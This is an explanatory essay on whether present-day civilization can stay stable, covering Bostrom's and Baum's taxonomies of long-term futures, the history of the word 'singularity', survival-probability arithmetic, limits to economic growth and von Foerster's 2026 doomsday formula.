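# Can the future stay as it is? Technological change and the stability of the present

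## What would it mean for the future to stay as it is?

The present is stable if human civilization can go on for centuries in something like its current form. Many people assume that it will, and picture the year 2300 with better machines but with nations, jobs, families and lifespans much like today's. The assumption matters outside philosophy because long-range policy rests on it. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) points out that arguments about nuclear waste, climate, population and research funding often depend on unstated beliefs about humanity's future. He defines the subject as how the fundamental features of the human condition may change or stay constant in the long run.

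The economist Robert Heilbroner (1996) argued in *Visions of the Future* that people have only ever looked at the future in three ways. In the first and by far the longest phase, which he called the Distant Past, they expected the material world to stay as it was. Kings hoped for triumph and feared ruin, but Heilbroner found no hint in the papyri and clay tablets that anyone expected the way ordinary people or even rulers lived to change. In the second phase, people in the industrialized countries came to believe that science and reason could master nature, and they looked forward to the results. In the third phase, which is mostly post-war, people still expect change, but they see impersonal forces behind it and find it threatening as well as promising.

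The dates are approximate. Bostrom, summarizing the book, starts the second phase at the beginning of the eighteenth century, while *Peeping over the parapets*, a review in Times Higher Education, ends the Distant Past around 1750 in the developed world and later elsewhere. The evidence for the first phase is also partly an argument from silence, based on what the few people who could write left unsaid. Still, Bostrom gives a good reason to believe it. Technology changed so slowly that people could have noticed only by comparing very long periods, and nobody had the archaeology or the detailed histories to do that.

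### State, trend and human condition

People in Heilbroner's first two phases had different ideas of a normal future. A farmer in the Distant Past expected his grandchildren to live as he did, while a Victorian engineer expected his grandchildren's lives to be better than his own by about as much as his was better than his grandparents'. Both expected things to go on as before, but their expectations could not both be true of the same century.

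The farmer expected a constant *state*, with the same tools, output and way of life. A standstill is a future in which technology and the basic conditions of life stay close to their present level. The engineer expected a constant *trend*, in which conditions keep changing at the same rate. The modern version of this expectation is business as usual, in which the world economy keeps growing by a few percent a year.

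An economy's output and its growth rate can both stay constant only if the growth rate is zero. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year doubles in about 35 years (ln 2 / ln 1.02). It is about seven times its original size after a century and more than fifty times after two. Even a forecast that growth will just continue at its ordinary 2 percent therefore implies that the world will produce about seven times as much as it does today within a long human lifetime. Output would stay where it is only if growth stopped, which would be a sharp break with the trend.

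Two percent is a cautious figure. Bostrom estimates that the world economy has doubled roughly every 20 years since the Industrial Revolution, which is growth of about 3.5 percent a year. At that rate, it would double five times in a century, a 32-fold increase.

The same arithmetic explains why the farmer did not need to distinguish a constant trend from a constant state. By Bostrom's figures, the human population grew from about 5 million 10,000 years ago to about 200 million in the year 1. That is a little over five doublings in some 8,000 years, or about one every 1,500 years. At that rate, the population would have risen by less than 3 percent over a sixty-year life, and wars and bad harvests would have hidden even that increase.

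A third thing that might stay the same is the basic *human condition*, meaning how long people live, how many of them there are, and who or what does the thinking. It can stay the same even as the economy grows many times over. Bostrom notes that there are at least a thousand times as many people as before agriculture, and that they live perhaps three times as long as their ancestors in the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages. He counts all of this as part of the human condition. He would call the world's condition posthuman only after at least one change on this scale: a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, a large share of people with mental abilities far beyond any human's today, near-complete control by most people over what their senses receive, or the near-disappearance of psychological suffering. He concedes that the list is vague and arbitrary, but a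 world with seven times today's output, in which people live to ninety and still run their own affairs, would fall far short of it.

### Sorting the possible futures

Bostrom uses this range to divide humanity's possible futures into four families. The first is extinction, in which the species dies out with no successor. (He treats the case in which humans turn into another species separately.) The second is recurrent collapse, in which civilization falls, recovers and falls again without end. This requires an unusual cause, strong enough to bring down every advanced civilization that arises but never strong enough to kill everybody.

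His third family is the plateau, a lasting levelling-off of technological capability. Development might stop at about the present level, which Bostrom finds implausible given how rapidly technology is changing, or it might continue well beyond that level but stop before altering the human condition. The last family is posthumanity, which civilization might reach gradually over a very long time or in a sudden leap. Bostrom uses "singularity" only for the leap.

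Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, a paper by the risk researcher Seth Baum and thirteen co-authors, divide the ground differently. They have four classes of trajectory:

- status quo, in which civilization persists in a state broadly similar to the present one;
- catastrophe, in which one or more events do it serious harm;
- technological transformation, in which radical breakthroughs put it on a fundamentally different course;
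- astronomical, in which it expands beyond the Earth.

A single future can belong to more than one class, since a breakthrough might lead to a catastrophe or to the settlement of space. The catastrophe class includes Bostrom's extinction category and also collapses that some people survive, with or without farming and industry. The two schemes differ mainly on steady growth. Bostrom treats slow, unspectacular growth as one route to posthumanity, while Baum and colleagues place the continuation of current trends under the status quo.

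Baum and colleagues call the question of what counts as a status quo trajectory "a fuzzy and debatable matter". It could mean continuity in the state of civilization, in the trend, or in the way the trend is changing (mathematically, in a quantity, its first derivative or its second). World population illustrates the third kind. It is rising at a slowing rate, so neither the state nor the trend is constant, but the slowing may continue smoothly for decades. Baum and colleagues would count any population within the United Nations' projected range for 2100, roughly 9.5 to 13.5 billion people, as a continuation of the status quo.

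Baum and colleagues also note that economic growth, new technology and environmental damage, compounded over centuries, would probably lead to something very unlike the present, with no clear year when it stops being the same civilization. They ask whether today's world even continues the status quo of 1,000, 100 or 30 years ago. Forecasts of disaster and forecasts of transformation often extend the same current trends. Baum and colleagues settle for defining a status quo future as one whose important features would look broadly familiar to an observer from today. This is workable, but it leaves the observer to judge which features are important and what counts as familiar. Much of the disagreement over whether "things will stay the same" comes from people having different features in mind.

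In this debate, calling the present *unstable* means that it is likely to end, whatever comes next. A pencil standing on its point is unstable even though nobody can tell which way it will fall. Extinction, collapse, a posthuman civilization or a few centuries of ordinary growth would each end the present state of the world. The end need not be sudden or bad, and some features of the present could survive it. Bostrom's example is liberal democracy, which the political scientist Francis Fukuyama once described as the final form of human government. Bostrom observes that Fukuyama could be right and the general condition of intelligent life could still cease to be a human one.

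### Where the word "singularity" comes from

The most dramatic way the present could end has been called a singularity since the 1950s. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, as 1/*x* does at zero. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend and colleague, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in the form we know. Ulam discusses this in only one sentence and doesn't say when or how it would happen. He paraphrases the conversation, so the word may be his own and not von Neumann's. Just before this, he quotes von Neumann directly on nearly the opposite possibility, that people might lose interest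 in science and turn to "entirely different things".

Seven years later, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". It is a feedback loop, because each better designer the process produces can then design the next. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess about the later ones, which other machines would design.

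Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined Ulam's word with Good's mechanism in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He listed four routes to intelligence greater than human: computers that "wake up", networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. Good had thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before 2000, and Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He took von Neumann to mean ordinary progress that had become very fast, which he thought missed the point. Without superhuman minds, he wrote, there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

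Vinge also used "singularity" in a second sense, to mean a point where "our models must be discarded". He believed that science-fiction writers had encountered it first. The more carefully they extrapolated, the sooner they came to a future they could not describe.

By the 2000s the term had spread well beyond these three writers. Anders Sandberg counted nine meanings in the literature in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009). One of them, the point at which growth stops accelerating and starts to slow, is nearly the opposite of what most people mean by the word. Sandberg found that the nine fall mainly into three groups, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had already described on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007) as rival schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder one.

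*Accelerating change* is the idea that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In the bolder version, this acceleration follows curves smooth enough for forecasters to predict when new technologies will arrive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate.

The *limit to prediction* is Vinge's idea that minds more capable than ours would make the future different in kind from anything we have experienced. In its bold form, the idea is that nobody can predict anything about that future, because predicting what a superior mind will do requires being at least as intelligent. For example, anyone who could always predict a chess computer's next move would have to play at the computer's level.

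The core claim of the *intelligence explosion*, Good's loop, is that technology that improves intelligence will speed up its own improvement. The bold claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until intelligence is far above the human level.

Yudkowsky observed that the three schools' core claims support one another, while their bold claims tend to conflict. For example, extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people, conflicts with the second school, which holds that prediction is impossible beyond that point, and with the third, which expects a sudden jump rather than a steady pace. Refuting Kurzweil's dates therefore doesn't refute Good's argument. The schools also differ in what they imply about whether the future can stay as it is. Accelerating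 change would rule out a constant trend, and an intelligence explosion would rule out a world in which humans do the thinking. The limit to prediction concerns only what anyone can know about the future, so by itself it leaves open how much will change. Even without any of the three, 2 percent growth is enough to rule out a constant state.

Despite these distinctions, some critics have mistakenly dismissed the whole idea of a singularity as physically impossible, because a mathematical singularity often involves a quantity that goes to infinity. Infinite progress in a finite time is one of Sandberg's nine meanings, but he adds that few people, if any, think it plausible. Vinge explained in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) that he had borrowed the word for a place where some regularity breaks down and the rules change, and that nothing there has to become infinite.

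## Why might a permanent standstill be improbable?

Bostrom argues against what he calls the static view, the familiar picture of a future with better gadgets and otherwise unchanged lives. He thinks this view is implausible because it would require an odd coincidence of timing, break long-established trends, and mean that none of several foreseeable technologies ever has its expected effect. His argument doesn't rely on a singularity, or even on faster growth. He also argues against the static view in a shorter piece for a companion to the philosophy of technology.

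### The case against the static view

Even if development stops at some point, it would be a strange coincidence for humanity to have reached its final condition only recently, in the middle of an exceptionally fast period of change. Bostrom cites the historian of technology Vaclav Smil, who judged that the past six generations brought the fastest and deepest change in 5,000 years of recorded history.

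How strange a standstill would be depends on the shape of the whole curve. Suppose that technology starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off in a symmetrical S-curve. Growth is fastest exactly halfway up, when as much progress lies ahead as behind. That supports Bostrom's argument only if the fastest change is happening now, and Smil also maintains that the 1880s were the most innovative decade in history. Bostrom mentions this later in his paper as an objection to Kurzweil, but it weakens his own argument too. If innovation peaked in the 1880s, the levelling-off could have been under way for more than a century, and a stop in the next century would be less of a coincidence.

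Bostrom calculates that if the world economy keeps up the pace of the last half-century, the world will be seven times richer by 2050 and almost fifty times richer by 2100. These figures look too high. A sevenfold increase between 2007, when he circulated the draft, and 2050 requires growth of about 4.6 percent a year, but in the companion piece he says growth averaged about 3 percent over the previous three decades. Even at 3 percent, the economy would grow between three- and fourfold by 2050 and about sixteenfold by 2100, which is still far from a standstill.

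A more serious problem is that the trend is short. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) treats technological development as a balance between innovations, which add to it, and bottlenecks, which hold it back. In its most pessimistic case, there are many bottlenecks and few innovations, and the exponential development of the last few centuries is an anomaly that will level off during this century. A return to slow change would then break a trend of a few centuries and restore one that lasted for most of human history. Bostrom's premise therefore shows that a standstill would need a cause, but it doesn't rule one out.

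His list of foreseeable technologies depends less on the overall trend, because a single one of them could change the human condition even if growth slowed elsewhere. He expects virtual reality to fill a growing share of people's experience, and surveillance to track where people go and even what happens inside their bodies. He also lists drugs that adjust mood and character, molecular manufacturing and machine intelligence. His most striking figure is about aging. A person who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would live for about a thousand years on average. (At a constant risk, the average wait is one divided by the yearly risk, so this corresponds to a 0.1 percent chance of dying each year.)

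Even if technology stopped changing, the human population might not stay the same. In the companion piece, Bostrom points out that the human species is not in evolutionary equilibrium. People in rich countries have far fewer children than they could raise, so any inherited or taught tendency toward large families should spread. His example is the Hutterites, an Anabaptist group that opposes birth control. Its women averaged nine children each, and the group grew even though many members left. If today's economy and technology stayed as they are, groups like this would make up a growing share of the population, and incomes would eventually fall back toward subsistence, as the economist Thomas Malthus predicted in 1798. Bostrom thinks culture could bring this about faster than genes. A lasting standstill in the human condition would therefore require stable birth rates as well as stable technology.

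### The Technological Completion Conjecture

Any list of future technologies may contain mistakes, so Bostrom also offers a principle that doesn't depend on any particular technology, the Technological Completion Conjecture. Under this conjecture, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology could provide within physical laws and material constraints, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases.

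If the conjecture is true, research funding decisions affect when capabilities arrive but not which ones eventually arrive. Bostrom argues that even if nobody works on a technology directly, better instruments and understanding from other fields may open another route to the same capability, or make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. He compares research to pouring sand into a large but finite box. Where people pour determines where the sand piles up first, but the whole box eventually fills if they keep pouring.

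He gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve, however long people work on it. Or people might be able to develop some technology but never do so, even though research in general continues.

Gravity pulls sand into empty corners, and the conjecture depends on something similar drawing research into neglected areas. Falling costs make a neglected technology easier to build, but somebody still has to want it. The conjecture is therefore most convincing for capabilities that many people have reason to want, such as longer healthy lives. EA Forum's entry *Technological completion conjecture* omits the words "important" and "basic" and extends the conjecture to all technological capabilities that physics allows. That version is much easier to doubt, since some possible capabilities are so specialized or useless that nobody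 may ever develop them.

Even Bostrom's version allows for a plateau. He notes that someone could accept the conjecture and still believe that research will stop before it is complete. He also notes that obtaining a capability doesn't mean using it, and a civilization might learn how to keep people alive for a thousand years and then forbid doing so. But if physics permits a posthuman condition, the conjecture does exclude a future in which research continues indefinitely and people stay as they are only because they never find out how to change.

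### Impossibility and difficulty

If technology levels off before it alters the human condition, something has to stop it. Besides a collective decision to stop, Bostrom considers two possible causes. Natural law might forbid a posthuman condition, or one might be too difficult to reach.

Bostrom quickly rejects the idea that a posthuman future is impossible, because the known laws of physics appear to permit posthuman forms of organization and the technologies needed to build them. He judges such possibilities through what the engineer Eric Drexler calls theoretical applied science, which uses simulation and derivation from established laws to study systems that nobody can build yet. He concedes that this method won't settle every case.

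The reply is stronger than its brevity suggests, because a life expectancy above 500 years is enough to meet Bostrom's definition of posthuman. That requires a yearly risk of death below 0.2 percent, and by his figures a 20-year-old's risk is already lower. Bodies with such a low risk are evidently physically possible. Whether medicine could keep the risk that low for centuries depends on how well it could repair the body, and no known physical law rules out the necessary repairs.

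Difficulty is harder to dismiss as a possible cause of a permanent standstill. Bostrom argues that a large number of hard steps would only make progress take longer. He thinks people could complete the challenge given enough time, provided they can divide it into "individually feasible steps".

Bostrom's argument partly assumes what it should prove. Saying that every step from here to the goal is feasible is almost the same as saying that people can reach the goal, and he gives no separate evidence that the steps are feasible. But he states the claim as a conditional and uses it only to show that the length of the path is not in itself an obstacle. Someone who believes in a plateau would have to point to a difficulty other than length.

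A long sequence of feasible steps may still go unfinished if the steps get slower. Suppose the first step takes a year and each later step takes twice as long as the one before. Thirty steps would take just over a billion years, by which time the Earth might no longer be habitable. Real research may slow down far less than this, and the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find needs separate treatment, but the condition "given enough time" may not be met.

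Bostrom's argument also requires that people can try again after a failure. If a project had a hundred steps, each with a 90 percent chance of success, and a single failure ended it for good, the chance of finishing would be about 1 in 38,000. In research, a failed experiment uses up time and money, but people can usually run another one.

Bostrom accepts that the argument would fail if every route to a posthuman condition required enormously complex systems that tolerate no errors, and engineers could neither develop them by trial and error nor assemble them from separately tested parts. Difficulty could then explain a plateau. He discusses two writers who saw barriers of roughly this kind. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that attempts to make complex systems safer often backfire, because each safety mechanism adds parts that can interact in unexpected ways. Bostrom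 gives the example of a site that employs more security guards, which increases the risk that an attacker can recruit one of them.

The other writer is the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who described the problem in software in *One Half a Manifesto*, an essay on the website Edge, in 2000. Computers were doubling in speed every year and a half or so, but programs were not improving to match. Lanier's example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop. It had once taken about an hour, and ten years later, on a far faster machine, he had to leave it running overnight. He gave several causes:

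- The work a program has to do often grows faster than the amount of data, so that twice the data takes much more than twice the time.
- Parts of a computer improve at different rates. Disks had grown faster than the connections to them, which created a bottleneck.
- Large programs accumulate old code, and pieces written in different contexts are incompatible in subtle ways.
- Software is brittle. It "breaks before it bends", so a small error can stop the whole program.

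Lanier asked whether all this came from human error or from the nature of software. He supported the second possibility with an analogy from biology. Germs quickly evolve resistance to drugs but would take a very long time to evolve into owls, and he suspected that things that can change quickly can't change very much.

None of this establishes a permanent barrier. Lanier wrote that faster hardware would not outrun these problems without intellectual achievements that nobody could yet foresee, but he did not rule out such achievements. His biological analogy also suggests that progress is slow more than that it is impossible, since evolution did eventually produce owls from single-celled ancestors. According to *Jaron Lanier tells coders to start from scratch*, a post on the blog Workbench, he believed that programmers would never get beyond about 30 million lines of code without giving up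 many of their accumulated assumptions about computers. The Linux kernel has since passed that size, and Linux has the Unix design that Lanier complained about in his essay.

Bostrom's main reply to Perrow and Lanier is that a plateau would require barriers in biotechnology, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and every other technology that could lead to a posthuman condition. He considers this unlikely. The probability depends on whether the barriers have a common cause. If three routes each had an independent 50 percent chance of being blocked, the chance that all three were blocked would be 12.5 percent. If a single limit on human ability to manage complexity decided all three cases, that chance would be 50 percent.

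Bostrom considers one cause that could stall many fields at once, the complexity of society as a whole. Joseph Tainter argued in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* that societies solve their problems by adding bureaucracy, infrastructure and specialists, until the burden of the extra complexity exceeds its benefits. Bostrom answers that Tainter's theory explains collapse and would have to be modified to explain a plateau. He adds that posthuman technologies might not need a more complex society than today's. Both answers are reasonable, but neither addresses a limit on how much complexity engineers can understand, which would affect every field that depends on engineering.

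### The mathematics of lasting forever

Bostrom has another argument that doesn't depend on identifying the cause of a plateau and applies to any pattern that keeps civilization within a narrow band of development. He states it for recurrent collapse. If each cycle has some chance of ending in extinction or in a posthuman civilization, then "with probability one the pattern will eventually be broken", unless that chance converges to zero fast enough. He thinks a plateau also becomes less likely to last the longer the period considered.

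The condition at the end does much of the work. Let *p*ₜ be the yearly chance of change in year *t*, meaning the probability that a state which has lasted until then ends within that year. The probability that the state survives *n* years is

(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ).

Even a yearly risk that people would hardly notice in a lifetime makes permanence almost impossible. If a state of affairs has a 0.1 percent chance of ending each year, its chance of lasting *n* years is 0.999ⁿ. That gives it a 90 percent chance of surviving a century, a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving ten thousand.

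Now suppose that the yearly chance of change falls over time, and is 1/(*t* + 1) in year *t*. The chance is one half in the first year, so the state survives that year with probability 1/2. It survives *n* years with probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... × *n*/(*n* + 1). Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves 1/(*n* + 1). This tends to zero as *n* grows, so the state still ends with probability one, even though the yearly chance of change also tends to zero.

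If the chance that the state ends in year *t* is instead 1/(*t* + 1)², most of the terms cancel again, and the probability that it survives *n* years is (*n* + 2)/(2*n* + 2). This tends to one half as *n* grows, so the state has an even chance of lasting forever.

| Years survived | Chance 0.1% every year | Chance 1/(*t* + 1) in year *t* | Chance 1/(*t* + 1)² in year *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 1 in 101 | 50.5% |
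| 1,000 | 37% | 1 in 1,001 | 50.05% |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 10,001 | 50.005% |
| Forever | 0 | 0 | 50% |

In general, a state has a nonzero chance of lasting forever if and only if its yearly chances of change add up to a finite total, assuming that no single year makes change certain. If the chance of change in a given year is *p*, the chance of surviving that year is 1 − *p*, which is never greater than e^(−*p*). The probability of surviving forever is therefore at most e raised to minus the total, which is zero if the total is infinite. If the total is finite, then after some year the remaining chances add up to less than one half, so the probability that the state ends after that year is also less than one half. For example, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, while 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … never exceeds 0.65.

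These two examples start with a high risk of immediate change, but permanence doesn't require that. If the yearly chance of change starts at 0.1 percent and shrinks by 1 percent each year, the yearly chances add up to only 0.1, and the state has about a 90 percent chance of lasting forever. Bostrom's argument therefore depends on whether anything would make the chance of change fall in this way. He allows that a very stable political system with strong surveillance powers, a form of lock-in, might do so, and he therefore considers a plateau somewhat more likely to last than a cycle of collapses.

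Uncertainty about the yearly chance has a similar effect. If someone is 90 percent confident that the chance is a constant 0.1 percent and 10 percent confident that it is exactly zero, their probability that the state survives never falls below 10 percent, however distant the date. Only someone certain that the yearly chances add up to infinity can conclude that the state will end with probability one.

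*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies the same mathematics to the possibility that a standstill ends in a catastrophe people cause. The paper assumes that every level of technology carries some yearly risk of such a catastrophe. If technology stops at one level, the yearly risk stays constant forever, so the yearly risks add up to infinity and survival is impossible. The paper also imagines a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than it is now, but the world would have to live through its nuclear standoffs again, and with enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in disaster. A later version of the paper (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) criticizes much of the economic literature for treating stagnation as perfectly safe.

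Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result that stopping technology is fatal in the long run assumes that risk stays constant when technology does. But people might get better at living with the weapons they have. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which policies and safety tools improve independently of other technology, so that risk is multiplied by (1 + *t*)⁻². If the rest of technology stayed at its starting level of 1 in that example, the total risk would be finite, and civilization would have a 37 percent chance of never suffering the catastrophe.

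### Ever and when

Baum and colleagues reach a conclusion similar to Bostrom's by a different argument. They think it rather unlikely that any status quo trajectory will persist into the distant future, and expect civilization either to die out or to transform. The Sun's growing heat will make the Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years. The record of mass extinctions suggests that, long before then, a civilization like today's would meet a disaster it could not survive without radically new technology or settlements in space. They also cite the great changes that agriculture and industry brought, and take the speed of technological and social change today as a sign that some major transformation is likely relatively soon.

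They concede that they may underestimate how durable the status quo is. Past upheavals may no longer be a guide, civilization may be good at avoiding or absorbing catastrophes, and breakthroughs and space travel may be hard to achieve. But they think the opposite mistake is at least as possible, because people may see their own civilization as sturdier than it is.

Most of these reasons apply to very long periods. The Sun and the mass extinctions have almost no bearing on the year 2300. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, cited by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, put the risk of human extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000 per year. At that rate, humanity would have about a 99 percent chance of surviving natural risks for the next ten thousand years. Only the argument from today's rapid change gives a reason to expect the status quo to end soon, and it depends on extrapolating recent trends.

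The archaeological record shows that a near-standstill can last hundreds of thousands of years. *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin* (Braun, Palcu Rolier and colleagues, 2025) describes a site in Kenya where early toolmakers worked in the Oldowan tradition, one of the oldest ways of making stone tools. George Washington University's announcement *Stone Tools Through Generations* (2025) dates the tools to between about 2.75 and 2.44 million years ago and reports that the tradition continued through recurring wildfires and droughts. If the yearly chance of change had been 0.1 percent, the probability of the tradition lasting 300,000 years would have been less than 1 in 10¹³⁰, so the true yearly chance must have been much smaller. The toolmakers were not modern humans, and nobody at the time was living through rapid change. Their way of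 life did eventually end, but a prediction that it would end within a thousand generations would probably have been wrong.

Bostrom asks people who doubt that radical technologies will arrive whether they think the technologies are impossible or only that they will take a long time, perhaps fifty years, two hundred, or ten thousand. This is a good challenge to anyone who says "never", but it gives no reason to prefer fifty years to ten thousand. For change to be more likely than not within a century, the yearly chance has to be about 0.7 percent. At 0.007 percent, change still comes eventually with probability one, but it takes almost ten thousand years to become as likely as not. A skeptic who expects the human condition to last another five hundred years can therefore accept Bostrom's whole argument against permanence, and will probably be right if the yearly chance of change is 0.1 percent.

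## What does the record of economic growth say about the future?

Growth of 2 percent a year would end the present state of the world within a lifetime or two, but it can't go on forever. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argues in *This Can't Go On* that it could hardly last another 10,000 years, because the galaxy doesn't contain enough atoms to sustain it. He adapted the argument from the economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias.

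### How long growth could last

If the world economy grew by 2 percent a year for 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Karnofsky estimates that the galaxy has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, using a high figure for its mass and assuming that all of it is hydrogen, the lightest element. Nobody could bring back matter from another galaxy in that time without traveling faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support at least three economies the size of today's world economy.

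The result barely depends on the details. If Karnofsky's count of atoms were a million times too low, growth could continue for only about 700 more years. At 3.5 percent a year, roughly Bostrom's estimate for the period since the Industrial Revolution, the economy would reach the same size after about 4,700 years.

Energy would run out sooner. Karnofsky cites a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy, who assumed that energy use grows by 2.3 percent a year, or about tenfold per century. At that rate, people would need the Sun's entire output within 1,400 years. The galaxy has about 100 billion stars, enough for another eleven tenfold increases, so growth would have to stop after about 2,500 years. This assumes that the average star is as bright as the Sun, but a tenfold error would move the date by only a century. Most of the galaxy's stars are also too far away to reach in 2,500 years. The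 volume of space within reach grows at most with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than exponential growth.

One objection is that economic output measures value, which can grow without using more matter or energy. A new drug can be worth far more than an old one without containing more atoms. Karnofsky accepts that people might conceivably learn to support several civilizations like today's on each atom. But he thinks this would require transforming life and society far more radically than ever before, and he wouldn't bet on it.

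His reply shows what continued growth in value would involve, though it doesn't prove that such growth has to stop. If the population stayed the same, the average person would become more than 10⁷⁰ times as rich, and it is hard to imagine what that could mean for someone with a human body and lifespan. Prices raise another difficulty. If energy use stopped growing while total output continued to grow, energy's share of all spending would have to shrink toward zero. Eventually, one person could afford to buy the world's whole energy supply, and its owners would have good reason to charge more.

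Another objection is that a limit thousands of years away doesn't matter to anyone now. Karnofsky replies that 8,200 years is less than the time since people began farming. Growth of a few percent a year has lasted only a couple of centuries, and he concludes that the present century will probably be among the 80 or so fastest-growing of all time. His argument is a good reason to consider the present unusual, but it has little bearing on the year 2300. At 2 percent growth a year, the economy would by then be a little over 200 times larger, still far below the limit set by the number of atoms.

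For a civilization that stays on Earth, the energy limit is much closer. People use roughly one ten-thousandth as much energy as the planet receives from the Sun. If their energy use grew at Murphy's rate, it would match all of that sunlight in about 400 years.

### Stagnation, explosion or collapse

Karnofsky describes three ways business as usual could end, though he adds that something else might happen. In *stagnation*, growth slows until the economy reaches a maximum size, and people can then argue only about how to divide it. In an *explosion*, growth speeds up until it reaches its limits. In a *collapse*, a catastrophe kills everyone or sets civilization back so far that it never again grows as fast as it does today.

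Explosive growth would reach its limits very quickly. Karnofsky calculates that an economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most 20 years. It would then have to stop growing, so explosive growth would also end in a plateau, though at a far higher level than today's.

Because growth has sped up over the long run, Karnofsky doesn't think stagnation is the most likely of the three. The limit calculation doesn't support this view, since it shows only that growth of a few percent a year must end, and either a slowdown or a speedup would end it. His case for an explosion therefore depends on what the historical record shows and on whether the cause of past acceleration still operates.

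### Why accelerating growth can have an end date

Growth is almost certainly much faster now than in the distant past. Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) assembles estimates of world population going back a million years. By his figures, population grew by less than 0.00073 percent a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, by 0.037 percent a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.073 percent a year from then until 1600. In the 1960s it grew by 2 percent a year. The doubling time fell from about 100,000 years to 35.

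In exponential growth, the growth rate stays the same however large the growing quantity becomes. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises with the size. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes this as

growth rate of *y* = *s* × *y*^(*B*),

where *y* is the size of the population or economy and *s* is a positive constant. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is greater than zero, *y* becomes infinite at a definite date.

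The case *B* = 1 shows why. The yearly increase in *y* is then *s* × *y*², and by calculus 1/*y* falls by *s* every year. This means 1/*y* reaches zero on a date we can calculate in advance, and *y* becomes infinite on that date.

Doubling times give the same result. If *B* = 1, the growth rate doubles whenever *y* does, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 100 years, the next takes 50, then 25, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years. With a smaller positive *B*, output still becomes infinite, but later. Roodman's estimate of *B* for world output is 0.55, so each doubling takes about 68 percent as long as the one before. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. If doubling times kept shrinking at that rate, output would become infinite in about 2060.

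### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

The most famous prediction of this kind concerned population. In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years and fitted a hyperbolic curve to them. Their formula, published in the journal *Science*, was

population = 179 billion / (years left)^0.99,

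where the years left are those until late 2026. The exponent is so close to 1 that anyone can check the formula by simple division. It gives about 1 billion people 179 years before the end, in late 1847, and Bostrom puts the real date at 1835. On average, the formula differed from the 24 estimates by about 7 percent.

Von Foerster and his colleagues gave Friday, 13 November 2026, plus or minus five and a half years, as the date on which population would become infinite. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, takes the choice of a Friday the 13th as a sign that they were joking. But they were serious about overpopulation. They expected technology to keep producing enough food, so people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* used that phrase as a heading.

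The date passed last month, when a little over 8 billion people were alive. Kremer's population figures for 1960 to 1990 and Bostrom's for 2007 show when the formula became inaccurate.

| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2007 | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| 2026 | 205 | just over 8 |

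For more than thirty years, the real population was larger than the formula predicted. In 1987, Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Brad Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead in 1994, about halfway between the formula's publication and the predicted doomsday.

Comparing growth rates would have shown much earlier that population growth was falling short of the formula. In the 1960s, the population grew by 2.0 percent a year, compared with 1.6 percent in the formula. In the 1980s, it grew by 1.8 percent, while the formula required 2.4 percent. According to Roodman, the growth rate had peaked in 1968. By the time Umpleby's article appeared, the population was ahead of the curve only because of its earlier lead.

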